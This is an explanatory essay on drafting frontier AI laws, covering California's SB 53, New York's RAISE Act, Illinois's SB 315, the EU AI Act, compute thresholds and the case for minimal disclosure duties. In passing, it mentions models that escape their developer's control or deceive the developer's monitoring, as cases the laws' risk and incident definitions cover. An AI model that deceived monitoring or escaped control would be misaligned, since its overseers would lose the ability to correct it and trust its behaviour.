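# Writing AI regulation for fast-changing systems: obligations, thresholds and definitions

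## What a law on advanced AI has to specify

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT. The European Union passed its AI Act, which has a chapter on such models, in 2024. California passed a frontier law in September 2025, New York rewrote its own in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. Members of Congress have circulated several federal drafts.

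The three states' laws target rare and very large harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same wording. The laws mostly require disclosure. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the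 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

Laws on advanced AI are awkward to write because the models change within months. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, named seven frontier models in May 2026 and noted that the list keeps changing as developers train new ones. Instead of naming models, a statute needs a definition that still fits the frontier models of the day after all seven have successors.

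### Three drafting tasks

The drafter has to settle whom the law covers, what they must do, and what the technical words mean. The fact that makes a law apply to a model, a company or a use is its scope trigger. The duty itself is the obligation. Definitions fix the meaning of the terms inside both. Take a short invented clause as an example:

> A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations shall report any serious incident to the state within 15 days.

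The trigger is the 10^26 operations and the obligation is the report. The clause still needs definitions of "trained" and "serious incident".

Suppose three companies develop AI models. Alder, which has large revenues, used 3 × 10^26 operations in a single training run. Birch, a start-up, used 8 × 10^25 in its first run and another 4 × 10^25 when it later trained the same model to reason better. Cedar earns billions but has only a small model, which it made by distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) using about 10^24 operations.

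Alder has to report and Cedar does not. If the drafter changes the trigger to annual revenue above $500 million, Cedar has to report and Birch certainly does not. If the drafter keeps the original trigger but replaces the report with a yearly outside audit, the law covers the same companies and each of them pays more. Definitions also affect who must report and how often. Under the original trigger, Birch's position depends on whether "trained" includes the second round. If it does, Birch's total is 1.2 × 10^26 and it must report, even though the threshold is unchanged. (California, New York and Illinois all count later rounds.) If "serious incident" means only death or injury, Alder may go years without filing anything. If the term also covers models that deceive their developer's monitoring, Alder may have to file several reports in the first year.

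New York has already revised the definition of a frontier model in its AI law. The original definition, in the text published by the New York State Senate, required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and the March 2026 amendments removed both the cost threshold and the coverage of distilled models. The amendments also changed the test for a large developer. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered companies that spent over $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and over $100 million in total, while the amended law covers frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A young laboratory that spends heavily on compute but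 has little revenue therefore counted as a large developer under the original law but no longer does.

### Training compute and the laws that use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Sexton suggests picturing an abacus, with compute as the number of times the beads move. Engineers also write FLOPS, with a capital S, for operations per second, but the thresholds in these laws are for total operations rather than speed.

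10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A modern AI chip can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full capacity would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real runs take longer because they never keep every chip fully busy. The European figure, 10^25, is a tenth as large and would take the same chips under twelve days at full capacity.

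A scope trigger set at a fixed amount of training compute is a compute threshold, and all four of the enacted laws contain one.

| Law or draft | Status in early December 2026 | Scope trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | "High impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the European Commission can also designate models |
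| California, SB 53 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
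| Great American AI Act (US House) | Discussion draft | Same frontier-model definition as California, according to the Center for Data Innovation |

Under the EU's AI Act, crossing the 10^25 threshold creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, and the Commission can also include models below it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as consolidated in July 2026). In the three US states, by contrast, a model at or below 10^26 is outside the frontier category, whatever its capabilities.

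Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" whatever its revenue. It must publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. But the clause on civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. The New York penalty clause has the same gap.

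The states differ more in their obligations than in their triggers. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Congress has not settled on a federal AI law. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Restrepo describes a separate House bill, H.R. 9925, as a candidate for the first comprehensive federal framework (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Senate negotiators have a third text, which includes a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (*Senate AI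 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had cleared 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Where 10^26 came from

The American compute threshold began as an interim measure. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on the most powerful models they were developing. The order gave two definitions of these models, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) quotes both in full. The broad definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.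 The other definition, which companies were to use until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

No released model crossed the 10^26 threshold while the order that created it was in force. The Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model to cross it, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

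The threshold remained in use after the order ended because state legislators had already borrowed it. It appeared in SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, from which New York and Illinois took their current wording. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the threshold has no strong technical basis. That seems right, though I would give the objection less weight than the Center does if the threshold were used only to require reports on the next generation of models, since it would then have to be set above the present generation. It needs a better defence than its history provides if it is to permanently determine who owes safety duties.

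### Two ways to miss, and two ways to write a duty

Any fixed threshold will cover some models that pose no serious risk (over-inclusion) and miss some that do (under-inclusion). Compute thresholds are especially prone to both errors because they measure risk indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models come nowhere near causing a catastrophe. Under-inclusion leaves dangerous models outside the only regime meant for them.

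Drafters can guard against covering too few models or too many, often by changing a single word. The California Senate's May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to cover capable models that future developers might train cheaply. The final version dropped that test and covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost, so that models would be exempt if falling prices brought their cost below that level. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly joined the same two numbers with "or". A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations and cost $120 million to train is therefore a frontier model under the Illinois bill but not under the final SB 1047.

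Lawyers also distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what the law requires, like a speed limit of 50, while a standard leaves someone to judge it in each case, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. SB 53 has both. Its 15-day deadline for incident reports is a rule. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances", which is a standard, and a court would have to decide what that meant for a particular company at the time. The duty of care in the Senate draft is a much broader standard.

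The distinction between rules and standards applies to a law's scope as well as its duties. The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order was a rule, and a developer could check it with arithmetic. The order's broad definition was closer to a standard, because somebody had to judge what counted as a high level of performance at a dangerous task. Rules let developers know in advance what the law requires, but they go out of date. A standard can apply to new facts without an amendment, but a developer may learn only afterwards that it failed to comply.

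### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between the speeds of technical and legal change. Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that in Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11, 2026, and the House passed the bill 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, eight weeks after the first amendment. But the audits do not begin until January 2028, about eighteen months after the signing. That is longer than the roughly sixteen months the 10^26 category took to go from empty to occupied.

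The EU's 10^25 threshold shows the same lag. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) traced the threshold to 2023 and reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers began on August 2, 2026. The official text from the week before still contained the 10^25 threshold.

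Regulating earlier has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody has good evidence of what harm it will do. By the time that evidence exists, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

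In the findings of SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a simple numerical threshold, but the review is meant to keep the definition of "frontier model" up to date with the actual frontier, which may well require a more complicated test.

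Some people would start a law on advanced AI with the duties, and limit them to a short list that even opponents of heavy regulation accept. Supporters of compute thresholds want a threshold that a developer can check in advance, while supporters of capability thresholds want one based on what a model can do, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Others would regulate companies instead of models, according to their revenue or research spending, or regulate how people use the system. These groups disagree about whether training compute still identifies the most capable models, how precisely to write the duties, who should be able to change the threshold and how quickly, and whether a minimal law would be enough, or would stay minimal after it passed.

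## The case for a minimal set of duties that opponents of heavy regulation accept

Dean Ball advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In 2024 he helped write a federal bill to stop states from passing laws like California's SB 1047, as one of his co-authors recounts in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World. He opposes pauses in AI development and new laws on algorithmic pricing and algorithmic discrimination. "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation", he writes in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He makes one exception, for catastrophic risks, where he wants the law to require the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit those risks.

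Others who distrust regulation have reached similar conclusions. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, welcomed SB 53 because it requires disclosure and incident reports but leaves the technical methods to developers. John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

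None of these authors sets the argument out formally, but it has roughly four premises:

1. Some risks from frontier models are very large and would fall mostly on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.
2. Developers know more about those risks than anyone else.
3. Telling the public and the state what they know costs the largest developers little.
4. Any later decision, including a decision not to regulate, depends on that information.

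So the law should require the largest developers to disclose, and for the time being should require little else.

### Large harms to third parties

Ball argues that companies have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything they own. In his example, somebody uses a model released by Anthropic for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so a court could bankrupt the company and most of the damage would still go uncompensated.

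Suppose that a precaution costs the company $2 billion and lowers the chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion, to society, so somebody should pay for it. But the company can lose at most $800 billion, so the precaution is worth only $0.8 billion to its owners, and they would rationally skip it. Ordinary liability works well for harms that a company can pay for, but this company couldn't pay for $5 trillion in damage.

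Accepting this doesn't require a belief that AI will turn on humanity. Ball is sceptical of that and says that by catastrophic risk he means human misuse of an advanced system. (His own draft statute of 2025 was a little broader, since it also listed a model "evading the control of its developer or user".)

The premise on its own supports more than disclosure, though. If owners undervalue a precaution, publishing a document about it doesn't change their incentives unless somebody reacts to the document. Ball relies partly on the courts. His federal proposal, which he introduced in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* in October 2025, leaves the existing common law of negligence in place. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes how disclosure could support negligence law, since published safety policies create a record that judges and juries can use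 to decide what "reasonable care" means in AI development. That helps with mid-sized harms but much less with the $5 trillion attack, so somebody who cares mainly about such attacks will want stronger duties than these.

### What developers know and others don't

Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, but about two weeks after the veto they co-wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Both objected that the most advanced research now happens inside a few companies, which rarely publish it. They thought a badly informed public could pass foolish laws or fail to act when a response was needed, and that a company might even build a system of world-changing capability largely in secret. They called transparency "lower-downside" than other kinds of regulation.

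The academics whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after the veto reached a similar conclusion. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including how companies acquire data, how they test models before release and what happens after release. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the three people who led the work, had opposed SB 1047.

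Monitoring frontier AI companies also gives a government early warning about everyone else. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) predicted that any capability that is expensive today would cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. If so, the capabilities that the largest companies find in their newest models will soon be available to many smaller groups, some of them malicious. Because only a handful of firms work at the frontier, the state can monitor them without first building a large agency.

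### What disclosure costs

Ball's evidence that disclosure is cheap is that most frontier developers already write safety frameworks. A carefully drafted requirement, he says, is "not a major burden on large developers". His draft statute, Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would ask for a framework only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months. (He prefers a spending line to a compute threshold, for reasons he set out with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan.)

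The details of SB 53 mostly support his view. Every frontier developer must release a report with each new model that gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A junior employee could write most of this in a day. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card, the technical document a company usually publishes with a model, counts as the report if it already contains this information.

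The law also covered few companies at first. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to count as large.

Critics raise two concerns that these facts don't address. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 lets developers redact what would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Reason fears that routine filings will bury the important ones, because large developers must by default send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even if nothing has changed. Neither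 Ball nor Reason gives a dollar figure, so for now the claim that compliance costs little rests on what companies were already doing voluntarily.

### Evidence for a later decision

People who disagree about the size of the risk can agree on the fourth premise. Those who expect serious danger want reports that will reveal it, and those who think the danger is exaggerated can expect the same reports to show little of it. Reason points out that the field still has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and describes the framework and reporting provisions as a way to get the information legislators need to write better rules. Winter and Bullock make a more general case in *Radical Optionality*. They recommend that governments gather information and build expertise now and avoid heavy rules, because optimists and pessimists "should agree on building" that capacity even if they would use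 it differently.

Bommasani and colleagues call this "evidence-generating policy", and their discussion of incident reports shows how it could produce evidence against the need for new regulation. They note that when a reporting system uncovers a problem, an existing regulator may already have the power to deal with it, so no new AI law would be needed.

This only works if the reports are informative. A year without reported incidents is weak evidence of safety if the legal definition of an incident covers very little, and California narrowed its definition before passing the bill. No summary of the reports is available yet. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must send the Legislature its first anonymised summary on January 1, 2027.

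### What the shared minimum contains

SB 53 has five main duties, and versions of them recur in most of the proposals that followed. The published safety framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its security for unreleased models, its use of outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The state doesn't judge whether these practices are adequate. According to the committee, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk and sets no particular standard for doing so.

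The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

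Support for the five duties is uneven:

| Duty | SB 53 | Ball | Reason Foundation | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Required in his draft statute | Accepts | Support disclosure of safety and security practices |
| Report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No separate report, but the framework must stay up to date | Accepts | Support disclosure of testing before release |
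| Incident reporting | To the state within 15 days | The framework must state the developer's reporting commitments | Accepts | Support "adverse event reporting" |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on these risks | Backed it in 2024; absent from his 2025 draft | Does not discuss it | Support |
| Penalties for false statements | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Any breach of the disclosure duties counts as an unfair or deceptive practice | Does not discuss them | Support independent checks on safety claims |

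Bailey endorses mandated transparency in general, and he says the three state laws have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in common.

Everyone in the table accepts a published framework and some form of incident reporting. Fewer sceptics support whistleblower protection and penalties for lying, which is a slight problem because those two duties give readers some reason to believe what companies report under the other three. Ball's later bill omits whistleblower protections, but this probably reflects its narrow purpose more than a change of mind, since in 2024 he and Kokotajlo wrote that SB 1047's protections "ended up reasonably close to the ideal". The draft goes beyond SB 53 by making companies state in advance the conditions under which they would stop training or deploying a model.

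Bommasani and colleagues want more than this minimum. They take "trust but verify" as their motto and recommend third-party evaluation and legal protection for the evaluators. They say they aren't arguing for or against any particular bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required far more. Under the version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, developers would have had to take several steps before training a covered model, including writing a safety and security protocol and building the ability to shut the model down completely and promptly. They would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Los Angeles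 Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have prohibited deploying models that failed defined safety tests, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). It would have covered third parties who spent $10 million or more modifying someone else's covered model, Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

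SB 1047 would have required a developer to be safe enough in the judgment of a court or the attorney general, whereas SB 53 requires it to state its safety practices and follow them.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and his stated objection was largely about scope. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He said the central question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.

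That reasoning fits badly with what Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues, so by the test in the veto message its scope is no better and arguably worse. The bill's duties had changed. According to Transformer, Newsom gave in to industry pressure. The industry's campaign had concentrated on liability, which opponents such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator said would stifle small companies. A more charitable reading is that a narrow disclosure law misleads people less than a narrow safety law would, because it never certifies any model as safe. Newsom may have thought that, but he didn't make that argument in the veto message.

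### What California cut from SB 53

Wiener's second bill followed the recommendations of the governor's working group, and the Legislature then narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly committee recorded the changes in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed.

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
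| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Disclosed publicly | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
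| Models below the compute threshold | Some covered | None covered |

The loss of the audits mattered most in the short run. Transformer observed that without them, catching a company that breaks its own safety framework depends almost entirely on an insider speaking up. By then, the bill no longer protected contractors who did so. The change to the attorney general's power will probably matter more later, because both houses must pass every correction to the threshold.

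Even after these cuts, part of the industry stayed opposed. The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association would support the bill only with further amendments. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text. Anthropic supported the bill. The opponents of regulation who are said to accept this minimum are writers, think tanks and some companies. The trade associations had not accepted it when the bill passed.

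OpenAI's position changed. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By June 2026, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI was urging Congress to build on the three state laws, which it said showed "a meaningful consensus" on the core of frontier regulation. OpenAI has an obvious interest in replacing three similar laws with one, but it could have asked for a federal law with weaker duties and instead chose these as the starting point.

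### New York and Illinois adopt California's text

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, and the original act was closer to SB 1047. According to the Institute for Law & AI, which defended such bills, large developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that didn't implement these safeguards. The act would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

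The March 2026 amendments rewrote the act using California's language, including its central duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most of the changes made the law less demanding, but it became slightly broader in the size of harm it covers, because California's definition starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured.

Illinois's SB 315 started from the same text and added the yearly independent audit that California had dropped. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation, which requires sellers to make disclosures and leaves buyers to judge which investments are good. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated.

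If he is right, the convergence is weaker evidence than it seems, because three legislatures that copy one another have not made three independent judgments that the text is good. The support from both parties is more persuasive. The Illinois House passed SB 315 without a single vote against it, and in Michigan a Republican, Sarah Lightner, introduced a transparency bill. In Congress, the Great American AI Act would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to those of the states, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

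### The case for no AI-specific law

The best argument against even these minimal duties comes from the ordinary principles of regulatory analysis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* asks regulators to take four steps in order: demonstrate that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives and rank them. The first step requires evidence of a substantial and usually systemic problem, not just a plausible story about a market failure or a few selected examples. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. It argues that the technology offers large safety gains and that the country has been slow to accommodate it, and concludes that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance".

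The claim that disclosure is cheap also supports an argument against requiring it. If the big companies already publish these documents, a mandate adds lawyers, deadlines and penalties while producing little new information. It might even reduce disclosure, since a company that can be fined for a misleading sentence has a reason to publish less. Companies can also make voluntary commitments, as several leading ones did in autumn 2026 when they and the White House released a joint commitment on frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves important questions open.

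Outsiders can rarely meet a demand to prove a problem before asking for information, because the companies hold most of the proof. *Rules for Robots* itself names information gaps as a typical cause of market failure, so a disclosure duty is a fairly natural way to carry out its first step. The comparison with cars doesn't transfer well either. Car crashes are common and individually small, so results accumulate without any single disaster. With an attack that could kill thousands of people, the first real-world result would be the attack itself.

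Voluntary publication leaves out the companies that prefer not to publish. Lawfare describes SB 53 as formalising what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did and compelling others to do the same, including xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing. A company can still weaken its framework under SB 53, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Ball adds a political argument addressed to libertarians. Once models can serve as weapons, he says, national-security agencies will get involved regardless of anyone's views on regulation, and they may try to keep the technology for themselves. He would rather define the government's role narrowly in advance and eventually hand much of the work to private intermediaries between the state and developers. Events in June 2026 fit his prediction. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's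 two most advanced models, and the company suspended them for all its customers because the order was so hard to comply with. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, contrasted this improvised intervention with a regime whose requirements companies would know beforehand. A state disclosure law could not have stopped the federal order; at most, regular and credible reports make officials less likely to act on rumour.

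The complaint about conflicting state laws is harder to dismiss. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry but insists that it must displace state law, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The common text has reduced this problem but not removed it, since reporting deadlines still differ. Ball agrees with Londono about preemption, and his federal bill would impose permanent disclosure duties in exchange for a three-year ban on several kinds of state AI law. He also concedes that disclosure can turn into heavy regulation. Answering a reader on Hyperdimensional, he gave the example of climate laws that require a company to report how many megawatts of fossil-fuel energy it replaced with solar that year, which implies that it should have been making the switch.

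## The case for drawing the line by training compute

A law must specify who owes its duties, and all four enacted laws use training compute to do so. Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that a regulator needs an easy way to pick out the few models worth examining closely, and that training compute does this better than any other available number. They don't claim that compute measures danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes almost the same position.

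### What compute offers a regulator

As developers increase training compute, data and parameters, models' prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Lower error usually brings more capability, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

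The advantages of a compute threshold are mostly practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, because reserving tens of thousands of chips for months takes planning. The law can therefore impose duties before the model exists, such as protecting it from theft during training, whereas a capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold. SB 53 likewise covers a developer that has only "initiated the training of" a frontier model, if the developer intends to use enough compute.

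Outsiders can also check a model's training compute. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. SB 53 makes little use of this, because the report that a developer must publish with each new model doesn't have to state the model's training compute.

With a given design and training method, a developer can stay under a compute threshold only by accepting a less capable model. If the threshold were a benchmark score, the developer might be able to lower the score without losing anything useful. But developers can change the method, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists several ways to do so. By its estimates, reusing an existing model, such as through distillation, can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Using 100 to 1,000 times more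 compute on each answer can substitute for roughly 100 times more training compute. Heim and Koessler regard gradual efficiency gains as ordinary progress, not evasion. A regulator may not care about the difference, since either way a capable model ends up below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the threshold but adjust the compute count for these savings.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million, counting only rented chips for the final run. Few start-ups or university departments can spend $70 million on one model. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $35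 million after two years and under $10 million after a little over six.

### A first filter

Because training compute is such a crude measure, Heim and Koessler give it a limited role. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions could apply immediately, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this to ecological risk assessment in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a full study only if it does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

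This two-stage design answers the complaint that 10^26 operations don't make a model dangerous. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some paperwork and testing, and the regulator can then leave it alone. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, so nobody finds the mistake. Missing dangerous models therefore undermines the design much more than catching harmless ones, which favours a low threshold with light duties. For the same reason, the design looks weaker if highly capable models now fall below the threshold, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported of most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

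EU law follows the two-stage design more closely than California's does. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence and follow the rules while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the model still has the underlying capabilities. SB 53 allows no such argument, and it gives no regulator the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. But it mostly requires disclosure, which is about as much as Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can support.

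### How to calculate it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the chips use a parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. They then need about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives the usual approximation for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token:

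> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13), or about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, the European threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 1.0 × 10^26 operations, the American threshold.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. The other blocks do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should count only the active parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters on each token, the same training would take 1.0 × 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

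A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 30,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would finish training the dense 400-billion-parameter model in about 98 days. An inspector can use one method to check the other.

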